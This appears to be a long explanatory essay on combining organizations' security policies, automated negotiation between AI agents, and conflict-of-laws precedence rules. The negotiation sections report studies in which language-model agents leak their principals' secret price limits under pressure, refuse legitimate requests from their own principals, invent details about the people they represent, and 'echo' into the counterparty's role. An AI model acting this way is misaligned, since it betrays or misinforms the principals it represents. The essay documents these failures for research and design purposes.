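Gong and Qian, in *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation* (1994), studied what can go wrong when organizations connect computer systems that were secure on their own. They set two principles for a safe connection. *Autonomy* requires the combined system to permit every access that an organization already permits within its own system, and *security* requires it to deny every access that the organization denies there. A connection may therefore add access between organizations, but not change access within any of them.

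Their model is deliberately simple. It treats each person and that person's one file as a single *entity*, and tracks only who can read whose file. If Alice can read Bob's file and Bob can read Carol's, the model assumes that Alice can read Carol's indirectly. This assumption is cautious, because Bob may never copy anything from Carol's file into his own, but it is realistic for an AI agent that answers outsiders' questions using everything it can read.

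One of their examples has six entities in two organizations. In organization A, a1 can read a2 and a2 can read a3, but not the other way around. Organization B has the same arrangement with b1, b2 and b3. The organizations are considering two links, one that would let a3 read b2 and one that would let b3 read a2.

| Links in place | Forbidden path inside A | Forbidden path inside B |
|---|---|---|
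| a3 reads b2 | None | None |
| b3 reads a2 | None | None |
| Both | a3 → b2 → b3 → a2 | b3 → a2 → a3 → b2 |

With both links in place, a3 can read a2's file by going through organization B, although A's own rules forbid it. An administrator who tested each link separately would have approved both.

### Checking an arrangement and finding the best one

Software can detect such paths quickly. It lists everything that each entity can reach, directly or through others, and compares the result with what each organization permitted before the connection. The time needed grows at most with the cube of the number of entities, so doubling the number of entities multiplies the time by up to eight.

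Repairing an unsafe arrangement is also easy if the organizations don't mind losing more links than necessary. They can start with no links, add the proposed ones one at a time, and keep each one that passes the check. The result is safe, and adding any of the rejected links would make it unsafe. It may not keep as many links as possible, though, because keeping an early link may rule out two later ones.

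Deciding whether a safe arrangement can keep at least a given number of links is *NP-complete*, and finding the one that keeps the most links is at least as hard. Software can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody has found a method that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical because each additional link doubles the number of combinations. Ten proposed links give 1,024 combinations, and 60 give more than a billion billion.

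Gong and Qian proved that no fast method can guarantee even coming within a fixed number of links of the best arrangement, unless fast methods exist for all NP-complete problems. The organizations also have to decide what "best" means. In another of Gong and Qian's examples, removing one link preserves two others, but removing those two instead preserves more access overall, because the remaining link opens more indirect paths.

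### Stars, trees and rings

Whether safe individual connections guarantee a safe network depends on how the organizations are connected. Gong and Qian proved that they do in a star, where one organization acts as a hub and every other organization connects only to it. A path that leaves the hub for a partner can return only from the same partner, so any forbidden shortcut would already appear when the hub checked that connection. The same holds for a tree, in which hubs connect to other hubs without forming a loop. New members can therefore join a star or a tree one at a time without anyone rechecking the existing connections.

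A ring has no such guarantee. Suppose a manager at Alder can read a clerk's file, but the clerk can't read the manager's. Alder and Birch agree that the clerk can read a planner's file at Birch. Birch and Cedar agree that the planner can read a dispatcher's file at Cedar, and Cedar and Alder agree that the dispatcher can read the manager's file. Each agreement is safe by itself, but together they let the clerk read the manager's file by way of Birch and Cedar.

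*Secure Interoperation in a Multidomain Environment Employing RBAC Policies* (Shafiq, Joshi and colleagues, 2005) describes the same failure in systems that grant permissions by job role. Combining the policies of several organizations can create a loop in one organization's role hierarchy, which gives junior staff the permissions of senior staff.

### How a third policy makes agreement harder

Even if no data passes indirectly, choosing settings that suit everyone can be hard. In *Methods and limitations of security policy reconciliation*, McDaniel and Prakash (2006) studied computers that must agree on security settings before they communicate. They found an efficient method for reconciling two policies and proved that reconciling three or more is intractable in the worst case.

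The difficulty comes from rules that offer a choice. A policy in the Ismene language can require certain settings, and can also use a "pick" statement to require exactly one of several options, such as one of two encryption methods. The software has to mark every possible setting as on or off so that all the policies hold at once. This is a form of *satisfiability*, an NP-complete problem.

A simplified case shows how the third policy can make the problem harder. Suppose each company has a list of pick statements, and each option appears in exactly one statement on every company's list. With two companies, choosing an option pairs one of Alder's statements with one of Birch's. The software has to pair off all the statements, and fast methods for such problems have existed for decades. With Cedar included, each option joins three statements, one from each company. Deciding whether such triples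 can cover every statement exactly once is NP-complete.

McDaniel and Prakash's practical answer was to rank the participants. *Ismene*, their report on the language, gives an example in which a group's policy offers a choice between B and C and another between D and E. If the first member requires B and E, the software selects those, and a second member that requires B and D has to stay out. Ranking is fast, but Wang, Jha and colleagues point out in *Security Policy Reconciliation in Distributed Computing Environments* (2004) that it can reject a set of policies even when a solution exists.

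McDaniel and Prakash also considered a majority vote on each choice, but if Alder, Birch and Cedar are each outvoted on one matter where they can't give way, none of them can take part. Ranking independent companies has a different problem, since someone has to decide which comes first.

Wang and colleagues avoided the hard cases by making all participants write their policies on the same hierarchy of choices. For the pump delivery, the top choice might be sea or air. The next level would list ports under "sea" and airports under "air". Each company crosses out the options it won't accept. The software keeps the options that nobody has crossed out, then works down from the top to find a complete plan. If the companies choose sea, the software never considers airports.

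The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of policies and the size of the hierarchy. Participants can also rank their options, so that the software finds a preferred plan instead of just an acceptable one. But they have less freedom in what they can write. For example, if Alder will pay for air freight only when it has 60 days to pay, the hierarchy has to place the payment choice below the transport choice, because two separate branches could not express the connection.

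Wang and colleagues tested their software in Condor, a system that runs jobs on idle computers. Negotiating the security policy took about 5% of the total running time, or about 10% including input and output. The software handled only two policies at a time, so the evidence that the method stays fast for larger groups comes only from the analysis of the algorithm.

### Worst cases and ordinary policies

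A worst-case result concerns the hardest possible inputs, which three companies arranging a delivery are unlikely to produce. If they propose 12 links, software can test all 4,096 combinations almost immediately. McDaniel and Prakash faced another NP-complete problem when they compared a group's access rules with a member's own. The members' policies they had seen usually had only a few clauses with few conditions, so the comparison needed little computing power.

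Larger problems are often manageable too. In *Reasoning About Secure Interoperation Using Soft Constraints*, Bistarelli, Foley and O'Sullivan propose using *constraint solvers* on the problem that Gong and Qian posed. These programs search for values that satisfy a list of conditions, and they rule out large groups of combinations without trying each one. Constraint solving is NP-complete in general, but Bistarelli and colleagues note that people still use it on many real problems.

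Organizations can also restrict what their policies may contain. *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies* (Halpern and Weissman, 2006) identifies a restricted form of logic that is still quite expressive but lets software quickly determine whether an action is allowed and whether policies are consistent. Gong and Qian found that software can quickly find the arrangement that preserves the most access when every organization ranks its entities in a single order, as military databases commonly do with levels of secrecy, and the proposed links form no loop by themselves.

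The worst-case results rule out a promise that software will always finish in time. An agent therefore needs a time limit and a separate result for timeouts, because running out of time shows neither that the policies are compatible nor that they conflict. A hostile counterparty might submit a policy designed to be slow to check, which is a reason to limit the size and form of the policies an agent accepts.

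### Choices that never settle

So far, the rules have stayed fixed while software searched for a solution. Organizations can also keep reacting to one another, and internet routing shows how sensible local choices can then repeat in a cycle without settling. The internet consists of many separately run networks. Each operator tells neighboring networks which route it currently uses to a destination, and chooses among the routes its neighbors offer according to its own policy.

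*The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) analyzes cases like the following. Networks 1, 2 and 3 each have a direct line to the same destination. Network 1's operator would rather send traffic through network 2, as long as network 2 is using its direct line. Likewise, network 2's operator prefers to go through network 3, and network 3's operator through network 1. None of them accepts a longer route.

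Any two of these networks settle immediately. If only networks 1 and 2 exist, network 1 goes through network 2, which uses its direct line. With all three, the routes keep changing:

1. Network 1 uses its direct line, so network 3 switches to going through network 1.
2. Network 2 can no longer go through network 3 and returns to its direct line.
3. Network 1 switches to going through network 2, which takes away network 3's route.
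4. Network 3 returns to its direct line, so network 2 switches to going through network 3.
5. Network 1 loses its route through network 2 and returns to its direct line, and the cycle starts again.

No choice of routes is stable, because at least one operator always prefers to switch. Griffin and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a set of routing policies has a stable outcome is NP-complete.

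Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, identified conditions that prevent the cycle. The conditions are based on the commercial relations between networks, in which a customer pays a provider to carry traffic, while two peers exchange traffic between their own customers. Each network must prefer routes through its customers to routes through its peers or providers. It may offer routes learned from a peer or provider only to its customers. No network may be its own provider through a chain of others. The cycle above would require each network to be a customer of the next one around the ring, which the last condition forbids.

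Operators have a financial reason to follow the first two conditions, because customers pay them for traffic and providers charge them for it. Operators also don't have to show one another their full policies. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so some networks that break them still settle.

Agents that rebook a delivery whenever a partner changes its plans could fall into a similar cycle. The three companies can prevent this by fixing the order in which they choose days. Cedar might choose its possible days first, Birch would choose from those, and Alder would choose last, with nobody reopening an earlier choice. The procedure would then end, though possibly without a delivery day.

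### Trust along a chain

Cedar's driver needs the phone number of someone at Alder to call when the truck arrives. Alder has checked Birch but knows nothing about Cedar. A federation's chain of signed statements could prove Cedar's identity, but it wouldn't show that Alder wants Cedar to have an employee's number. If Birch could pass Alder's trust on to others, it would in effect decide who handles Alder's data.

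ADR 0008, the proposal in which Microsoft chose intersection for calls between organizations, rules this out by default. Alder's agreement with Birch and Birch's agreement with Cedar create no trust between Alder and Cedar. The companies can make an exception on these terms:

- Alder and Cedar must both consent. Birch can introduce them but can't authorize the relationship.
- The chain can have at most two hops.
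- The lowest level of trust in the chain applies throughout. If Alder places Birch in tier 2 and Birch places Cedar in the less trusted tier 3, Alder's system treats Cedar as tier 3.

The consent rule is the most important of these, because it leaves the decision with the company whose data is at risk. The tier rule is cautious, but it works only if Alder and Birch mean the same thing by "tier 3". Otherwise, they have the Federal Bridge's problem of matching one organization's levels to another's.

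The two-hop limit could cause problems in freight. The chain from Alder through Birch to Cedar already uses both hops. If Cedar hires a local trucking company for the last 50 kilometers, that company is a third hop away and gets no trust through the chain, although its driver is the person who needs the phone number. Alder would have to make a direct agreement with the trucking company or give out a general number for the loading dock. Microsoft set the limit for a first version and didn't explain why it chose two. It left the full rules for longer chains to a later document and acknowledges that separate agreements at every hop don't scale to large, open networks.

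The proposal also can't stop Birch from forwarding a phone number it already has. Alder could avoid giving Birch the number by dealing with Cedar directly. Suppose Alder sends its dock manager's name and number to Cedar's depot in Hamburg, so both stay in the EU. But Birch can follow its shipments in Cedar's tracking system, which contained nothing about Alder's staff when Birch and Cedar set it up. If the tracking record now includes the delivery contact, Birch's agent in Ohio can read the dock manager's name.

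The direct agreement between Alder and Cedar means that the links among the three companies now form a ring. Gong and Qian's model lets organizations list forbidden links between their systems. Their main results apply these bans only to direct links, but they note that the fast check also works for indirect paths. However, the check would require all three companies' permissions, and Alder can't see what Cedar shows Birch. Before sending the name, Alder's agent should therefore ask Cedar who else can read the delivery record.

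## Negotiating the terms that the rules leave open

Whatever Cedar's agent answers about the delivery record, Alder and Birch still have to agree on when Alder pays. The periods they accept overlap from 45 to 50 days, but neither policy specifies one within that range. The agents can negotiate one if their principals have told them how much discretion they have.

### What an agent may bargain over

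Alder has to sort its rules before its agent makes any offer. The result might look like this:

| Matter | Agent opens with | Agent may go to | If Birch wants more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment period | 60 days | 45 days | Ask the purchasing manager |
| Total price | €18,000 | €20,000 | Ask the purchasing manager |
| Contact for the order | A department's address | No change | Refuse |
| Deletion of staff details | After 90 days | No change | Refuse |

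The goal of saving money should not override the rules on staff details. Suppose Birch's agent offers 5% off in return for a named contact. If Alder's agent has the general goal of getting the best deal, it may decide that €900 is worth more than keeping one phone number private. Alder should tell its agent not to relax the rules on staff details for any discount. The agent may still offer a role address, which Alder's rules allow.

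Separate limits also ignore how the terms depend on each other. Alder might accept 45 days at €45 a pump, or 60 days at €50, but not 45 days at €50. Its agent therefore needs to know how much each day of delay in payment is worth. At 5% annual interest, paying €18,000 one day later is worth about €2.50, so the difference between 45 and 50 days is worth about €12.

No company would pay a person to negotiate over €12, but software agents can do it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that automation can extend bargaining to supplier relationships that firms can't afford to negotiate one by one, and that an agent's systematic errors then spread across transactions along with its gains. If Alder places 10,000 such orders a year, an agent that always concedes on payment costs it about €120,000.

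### What a revealed limit costs

If Birch's agent learns that Alder will accept 45 days, it can offer 45 and refuse to move. Alder's agent can likewise insist on 50 if it learns that Birch will accept that. If neither learns the other's limit, they may settle between 45 and 50, or one may give up before they find a number both would accept.

A neutral program could take both limits in confidence and choose the midpoint, 47.5 days. But Alder would do better by claiming that its minimum was 49, since the midpoint would then be 49.5. Birch has the same incentive to claim a maximum of 46. If both companies exaggerate, the program finds no overlap and they lose a sale that both wanted. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when each side knows only its own limit, and a worthwhile deal may or may not exist, no voluntary procedure can both guarantee every worthwhile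 deal and make honesty each side's best choice unless an outsider subsidizes it.

Language models can reveal a secret limit by answering a question. Li and Shi (2026) illustrate this with a used car sale in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* The seller asks $15,000, would accept $12,000, and tells her agent to keep that minimum secret. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent replies that the seller would go as low as $12,000. The buyer then offers $11,500 in cash, and the agent accepts, adding that the seller seems motivated to sell.

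Li and Shi tested 13 models on conversations of this sort, in which a simulated counterparty probed and pressed the agent. Nine mostly protected their principals, but they still revealed secrets in 12% of the main conversations and 18% of a later set. Three others refused legitimate requests from their own principals. Special instructions and extra training reduced one kind of failure but worsened the other. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle phone disputes, so the company has an interest in the problem, although the results are unfavorable to the technology.

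Alder can avoid some leaks by keeping the 45-day limit out of the agent's instructions. A separate program would hold the limit and give the agent one permitted offer at a time, such as 60 days, then 55. The agent can't repeat a number it never received, although Birch can still infer something about the limit from how quickly the offers fall.

### Picking from published options

The simplest kind of negotiation is *matching*, in which each side publishes what it accepts and software picks something that suits both. WS-Policy, a W3C standard from 2007 for programs that call one another over the web, works like this:

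1. Each side publishes one or more *alternatives*. An alternative is a bundle of requirements that apply together, such as "encrypt the message and sign it".
2. Software compares every alternative on one side with every alternative on the other.
3. Two alternatives match if each requirement in either one has a requirement of the same type in the other.
4. The software merges each matching pair, and the two sides use one of the results. If nothing matches, they are incompatible.

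This general procedure compares the types of requirements but not the values inside them. A 60-day payment period would match a 30-day one unless someone had added a rule for comparing periods. An author can also mark a requirement as ignorable, which lets the other side leave it out of the comparison. That option is meant for behavior that doesn't affect the messages, such as keeping logs. Data retention doesn't affect the messages either, so a careless author could mark Birch's seven-year rule as ignorable, and Alder's software might never check it.

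The Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google announced with Shopify and several retailers in January 2026, matches the capabilities of shopping agents and merchants. A merchant publishes a profile that lists its capabilities, such as checkout, and extensions to them, such as discounts. The agent's request links to a similar profile. The merchant's software keeps the capabilities that appear in both profiles, then drops any extension whose underlying capability is missing. The result lists the functions the agent can use with this merchant, but not the price or the payment period.

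Matching can settle terms too, if a seller publishes them as complete packages. Birch might offer 30 days at €45.00 a pump or 45 days at €45.10. The 45-day package costs Alder €40 more in total, which roughly covers Birch's interest for the extra 15 days. Alder's agent would choose it without revealing that 45 days was its limit, and Birch wouldn't reveal that it would have accepted 50. But this works only if Birch happens to publish a package that Alder can accept.

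### Making offers in turn

Offers and counteroffers let the agents look for terms that nobody published. The Dataspace Protocol, which Catena-X and other European dataspaces use for agreements about data, gives every negotiation a current state and specifies who may send what in each state. The offers themselves are in ODRL. If Alder and Birch used the same states for the pump order, the exchange might go as follows:

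1. Alder's agent asks for 60 days, and the negotiation is *requested*.
2. Birch's agent replies with 30 days, which makes it *offered*.
3. Alder's agent asks for 50 days, so it is *requested* again.
4. Birch's agent comes back with 48 days, and it is *offered*.
5. Alder's agent accepts. The state is now *accepted*.
6. Birch's agent sends the full agreement, and the state becomes *agreed*.
7. Alder's agent checks that the agreement contains what it accepted and confirms this, which makes it *verified*.
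8. Birch's agent closes the negotiation, which is now *finalized*.

Either agent can end the talks at any point before the last step. The check in step 7 would catch a mistake like the changed contract number in Catena-X's example. The fixed states also stop an agent from accepting an offer that nobody made, but they don't determine whether an offer is sensible or how quickly an agent should concede.

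Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose a similar scheme for A2A, with separate message types for making an offer, accepting one and leaving. Each offer has a turn number, and the deadline can't change once the talks begin. Software between the two agents sends back any message that breaks the format. One proposed rule seems misguided because it would apply to what most people would consider ordinary bargaining. It would require an agent to give a reason if it makes an offer worse for itself two turns in a row, as Alder's agent does when it moves from 60 days to 55 and then to 50.

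### Releasing credentials step by step

Sometimes the agents have to bargain over proof before they can discuss terms. In *automated trust negotiation*, which researchers developed from about 2000, each side releases a sensitive credential only after it has seen a particular credential from the other. Suppose Alder wants Birch's technical drawings before it orders:

1. Alder's agent asks for the drawings. Birch's agent asks for an end-user certificate, which states what the buyer will use the pumps for.
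2. Alder shows that certificate only to suppliers that have passed a security audit, so its agent asks for proof of one.
3. Birch shows its audit result to any member of the trade federation. Alder's agent sends its membership credential, which Alder shows to anyone.
4. Birch's agent sends the audit result, Alder's agent sends the certificate, and Birch's agent releases the drawings.

The exchange would stop if Birch's rule were to show its audit result only to buyers whose end-user certificate it had already seen. Alder's agent would wait for the audit result and Birch's agent would wait for the certificate, even though each company has what the other wants to see.

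In these exchanges, an eager agent releases every credential its rules allow at each turn, which is quick but discloses more than necessary. A more careful agent first trades lists of requirements and then releases only the credentials the deal needs. But the lists can also reveal information. For example, a demand for a security audit suggests that the company making it has something sensitive to protect.

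A third party that both companies trust can break a deadlock by checking both credentials. Ninghui Li, Wenliang Du and Dan Boneh described a cryptographic alternative in 2003. Alder's agent encrypts the certificate so that only a holder of the right audit credential can open it, which means Alder doesn't need to see the audit result first. These methods work for facts that someone has already certified, but they can't prove that Birch will delete a name in 90 days' time.

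### Why P3P failed

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which W3C completed in 2002, was an attempt to automate agreement on privacy terms on the web. A website published its privacy policy in a form that software could read, and the browser compared it with the user's preferences. Early drafts allowed the browser and the site to negotiate, but W3C removed that part to make the standard simpler.

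Internet Explorer was the only major browser that made much use of P3P. It blocked some cookies, the small files that let sites recognize a visitor, unless the site sent a satisfactory summary of its policy as a string of short codes. In 2010 Pedro Leon, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined the codes from 33,139 sites and found errors in 11,176 of them. Thousands of sites had copied the same invalid codes from advice on how to stop Internet Explorer from blocking cookies. Google's string contained the sentence "This is not a P3P policy!", and the browser accepted it because it skipped codes that it didn't recognize. Microsoft later dropped support for P3P, and W3C declared the standard obsolete in 2018.

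Sites had little reason to write honest policies while only one browser acted on them, and because few sites used the standard properly, other browser makers had little reason to support it. Users rarely changed the default settings. Nobody checked whether sites did what their codes stated, and regulators seldom punished false statements.

Some of these causes matter less for companies' agents. A large buyer can require its suppliers to publish their terms, and a purchasing department has more reason than a web user to set its preferences carefully. But suppliers would still have an incentive to send whatever passes the check. If Alder's agent buys only from sellers whose policies promise deletion after 90 days, sellers will add that promise whether or not they keep it. Language models make it easier to write accurate policies, but also inaccurate ones that pass the check.

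### Trials with real goods

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the company's Claude model interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade and at what price. Agents built on Claude then haggled in a Slack channel without a negotiation protocol and made 186 deals without human approval. The deals were worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

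Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, but nobody carried out the deals from those. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The participants didn't notice the difference, and rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices.

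Some agents also made up details about the people they represented. That was harmless when two colleagues were arranging a day out with a dog, but Birch would have a problem if its agent invented a delivery date to keep the conversation going.

In a follow-up, employees in six offices sent agents to swap books. According to Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), after a five-minute chat the agents' ranking of ten books matched their person's on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the people they served. As in the earlier trial, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. For Alder, this is a reason to write down its limits and exchange rates, and to ask Birch which model it is using.

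### Simulated markets

Simulations can test agents more systematically but less realistically. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built an artificial market at Microsoft with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. Each customer wanted certain dishes or building services, along with features such as parking, and the customer's agent had to find a business that supplied all of them at a low price. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome. When the search returned more businesses, customers generally did worse.

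The agents also tended to take the first proposal that arrived, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. A seller could therefore win orders by answering faster instead of offering better terms. These rates don't measure how much customers lost, because a customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good proposals.

A buyer could counter this by having ordinary software hold back any acceptance until every supplier has replied or a deadline has passed. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) describes a message exchange that, after a buyer's agent calls for proposals, can accept one early or wait for all the offers. The agents in the tests were short Python scripts with no language model. The results show that the exchange can deliver messages from 12 agents within milliseconds, but not whether waiting leads to better deals.

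An agent can also go beyond being too agreeable and stop representing its principal. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations at Salesforce, mostly between customers' and sellers' agents that were booking hotels, selling cars or buying supplies. They use "echoing" to mean that an agent takes on its partner's role. In one conversation, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

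Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model, and echoing usually began after about seven turns. Most models echoed least in supply purchases. GPT-4o, for example, echoed in 17% of those conversations and 58% of car sales. More reasoning barely reduced echoing. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in roughly two thirds of conversations even when explicitly told to represent only the customer. The study covered only conversations that ended in a completed deal, so a company could not have detected the problem by counting completed deals.

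When the team made each agent state its role in a separate field with every message, the rate fell to 9%. Comparing that figure with 70% overstates the improvement, because the test left out the Gemini models, which included the worst performer. Still, the method takes almost no extra work and fits well with the fixed message formats that an order needs anyway.

Albayaydh and Zhao measured what fixed formats do for the quality of a deal. Two agents divided two goods, and each agent valued a different one more highly. Giving each agent all of the good it preferred would have produced the most value, while splitting both goods evenly would have produced 75% of that in the basic version of the task. They ran 30 negotiations for each method with each of two small Llama models:

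| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: share of best value | Llama 4 Scout: share of best value |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation (agreements only) | 75% | 76% |
| Fixed message types | 76% | 84% |
| Fixed types, with software checking each message | 78% | 83% |

The check made results more consistent for both models but added little value, and neither model did much better than an even split. An agent that settles at the midpoint on every issue would miss trades such as a slightly higher price in exchange for a longer payment period.

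In a separate test, Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, which makes honest bidding the best strategy. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value all 30 times, but Llama 3.1 did so only once. A procedure that rewards honesty therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular model will bid honestly.

### Prices and contradictory rules

None of these experiments gave two agents contradictory rules, where one agent had to obtain something that the other had to withhold. The table shows what each experiment tested.

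| Experiment | What the agents dealt over | Limits on the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Project Deal* | Prices of used goods | Each person's stated prices and wishes |
| Anthropic, *Project Swap* | Book swaps | Each person's taste in books |
| Bansal and colleagues | Price and fit | Required items and features, with other sellers available |
| Shekkizhar and colleagues | Rooms, cars and supplies | Budgets and opposed goals |
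| Albayaydh and Zhao | Shares of two goods, and an auction | Message formats |
| Li and Shi | Prices and confidential facts | Secrecy on one side, pressure from the other |
| Lorenzoni and colleagues | Scripted offers | When to accept |

Li and Shi came closest, because their agents had a firm rule about what to withhold, but the other side only wanted the information and had no rule requiring it. Birch's agent can't drop its request for a named contact, so it may press harder or look for a substitute that a merely curious buyer would never consider.

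Researchers could easily build a direct test from the pump order. One agent must obtain a contact, the other must not send a name, and a role address would satisfy both principals if either agent proposed it. They would count how often the agents found that solution, how often they gave up, and how often one of them broke its rule to close the deal. They would need to use current models, since the experiments here mostly used models from 2025 or earlier.

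### Who makes the final check

The best argument for letting language models negotiate is that they can propose options nobody listed. Matching software would reject the pump order over the requirement for a named contact, whereas a model can ask why Birch wants a name and suggest the loading dock's number instead. Salesforce's *The New AI Trust Architecture* argues more generally that companies can't script every situation and should give agents wide latitude within defined boundaries, as hospitals do with surgeons. Salesforce has an interest in this argument because it sells business agents, but *Project Deal* supports the argument to some extent, since its agents managed without a script.

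The same experiments show why the model shouldn't enforce the boundaries itself. Instructions to bargain hard had little effect, instructions to stay in role didn't stop echoing, and instructions to keep a secret sometimes failed. Reid and colleagues add that language models can lose track of a task over long contexts and are sensitive to small changes in wording. A policy engine that compares 44 days with a limit of 45 gives the same answer on every turn, regardless of how friendly the other agent is.

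A policy engine can enforce Alder's limits, but it can't assess whether Alder got a good deal. If Alder's agent starts echoing and accepts 45 days when it could have had 50, the engine will approve the deal. It also won't detect that the agent has mentioned the limit in a chatty message unless someone has built a separate check. Alder therefore also needs to review completed deals regularly to find weak bargaining.

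The engine should check every offer before Alder sends it, because Birch's agent may accept within a second. It can do this reliably only if the terms are in fixed fields. If the payment field contains "48 days" but the text beside it reads "we could also manage 40", the engine would approve the 48, and Birch might later rely on the 40. The companies should therefore agree beforehand that only the fields are binding.

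They also have to decide when a person steps in. Salesforce lists several possible points, including the middle of a negotiation, final approval and just before an agent walks away. Requiring final approval of every order would again leave a tired buyer clicking through 60 requests in a morning. Stepping in just before an agent walks away should be needed less often, and a sale is at stake when it is. If the agents have agreed on 48 days and still disagree only about the named contact, a buyer at Alder can phone Birch and ask whether a department will do.

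## Deciding whose rule governs when neither side yields

If Birch tells the buyer on the phone that it will accept only a person's name, Alder can buy its pumps elsewhere. Once the companies have a deal, walking away no longer helps. Suppose Alder gives in and sends an employee's name, but neither company changes its retention rule. On day 91, one company has to set its rule aside.

If neither company yields, they need a *precedence rule*, which determines whose rule governs a matter when the two contradict each other. This rule is easier to agree on before the order, when neither company knows which disputes will come up. Courts have used such rules for centuries because more than one country's law can apply to the same contract. Lawyers call this field *private international law* or *conflict of laws*.

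### How a European court chooses

Imagine that Alder never pays for the pumps. Payment was due in December, and Birch sues in Germany three and a half years later. German law generally gives a creditor three years from the end of the year in which the debt fell due, so Birch would be too late. Ohio law gives a seller four years, so Birch would be in time. The EU's *Rome I Regulation* (2008) sets out how courts in every EU country except Denmark choose between laws in contract cases:

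1. *Classify the question.* A time limit for suing could count as court procedure, for which courts use their own country's rules. American courts have traditionally treated it that way. Rome I makes it part of the law of the contract, so the German court can't simply apply the German limit.
2. *Find the connecting factor*, which is the fact that decides which legal system's rules apply. Under Article 3, this is the companies' own choice of law, if they made one. If they didn't, Article 4 points to the seller's home country for a sale of goods. An American state counts as a country here, so the answer is Ohio.
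3. *Apply the law it points to.* The court applies Ohio's four-year limit, even though Ohio is outside the EU, and Birch may sue.
4. *Check for mandatory rules and public policy.* The court makes sure that the result doesn't break a rule that applies whatever law governs the contract (Article 9) or offend German public policy (Article 21). A four-year limit does neither.

The seller's home country is a crude test, but both companies can work out the result before they sign. Article 4 also has an exception for a contract that is "manifestly more closely connected" with another country.

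Companies can escape many mandatory rules by choosing another country's law, so the check in step 4 catches fewer rules than one might expect. German courts, for example, strike out unfair standard terms even between businesses, and some German companies choose Swiss law partly to avoid this. Article 3 prevents such an escape only if everything else about the contract is in one country.

Article 9 covers a smaller group of rules, defined as those a country regards as "crucial" for protecting its public interests. A German court can always apply Germany's own such rules. It may also give effect to those of the country where a company has to perform the contract, if they make performing it illegal. Article 21 lets the court refuse to apply a foreign rule if the result would be plainly intolerable, such as enforcing a promise to pay a bribe.

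### The American approaches

An Ohio court would use the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws instead of Rome I. The American Law Institute published this guide in 1971, and many American states follow it. If the companies haven't chosen a law, the court looks for the state with the *most significant relationship* to the contract and the companies. It considers where they negotiated and concluded the contract, where they carry it out, where the goods are and where each does business. It weighs these facts by importance instead of counting them.

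For the pump order, the facts divide fairly evenly between Ohio and Germany. Some also mean little when agents make the deal, because the place of negotiation could be an Irish data center that nobody from either company has visited.

From the late 1950s, the law professor Brainerd Currie argued that courts should ask why each state has its rule. In this approach, called *interest analysis*, a conflict is *false* if only one state's purpose is at stake, and the court applies that state's rule. If both purposes are at stake, the conflict is *true*.

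New York's highest court dealt with a false conflict in *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963). Georgia Babcock and William Jackson, both from New York, were on a trip to Ontario when Jackson crashed the car, injuring Babcock. Ontario barred passengers from suing a driver who had given them a free ride, while New York allowed it. The court concluded that Ontario's rule existed to protect Ontario drivers and their insurers from dishonest claims. A lawsuit between two New Yorkers didn't affect that purpose, so Babcock could sue.

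Many conflicts between companies' policies are probably false in this sense. If Birch wants a named contact so that its staff can call someone about a late truck, it doesn't need one when Alder only downloads a manual. Santesson's example of two login federations is another false conflict.

An agent can recognize a false conflict, though, only if it knows why each rule exists, and companies seldom write that down. Alder's agent could guess, but it would have an incentive to guess that Birch's rule served no purpose in this case.

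Currie's method helps less with true conflicts. Currie thought that judges should not weigh one state's interests against another's, and that they should apply their own state's law. If agents did the same, each company's policy engine would apply its own company's rule, which is how the dispute began. California's courts use a different test, *comparative impairment*, and ask which state's purpose would suffer more if its rule were not applied.

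### Splitting a dispute and references that go in circles

The New York court indicated that Ontario's law, not New York's, would normally determine whether Jackson had driven carefully enough, since he was driving on Ontario's roads. Lawyers call applying different laws to different issues in one case *dépeçage*. Rome I also allows it, by letting the parties choose a law for only part of their contract.

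Alder and Birch could split their disputes in the same way, with Alder's rules governing staff details and Birch's governing accounts. But some terms depend on each other. Suppose Birch offers a six-month warranty and takes back unused pumps, while Alder's standard terms require a two-year warranty and give no right of return. If Alder's terms governed the warranty and Birch's governed returns, Alder would get both benefits, which neither company's terms provide. Birch may have been able to afford returns only because its warranty was short. The companies should therefore separate only matters that don't affect each other's price.

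References between legal systems can also go in circles. If a German rule points to Ohio law, and that includes Ohio's own rules for choosing which law applies, those rules may point back to German law. This is called *renvoi*. Article 20 of Rome I prevents it by excluding choice-of-law rules from the reference, so the German court looks only at Ohio's ordinary contract law.

Agents could get stuck in the same circle if each organization's policy defers to the other's rules. Birch's policy might be to follow the customer's rules on the customer's staff details, and Alder's to follow the supplier's rules on anything in the supplier's system. Each engine would refer the question to the other until one timed out.

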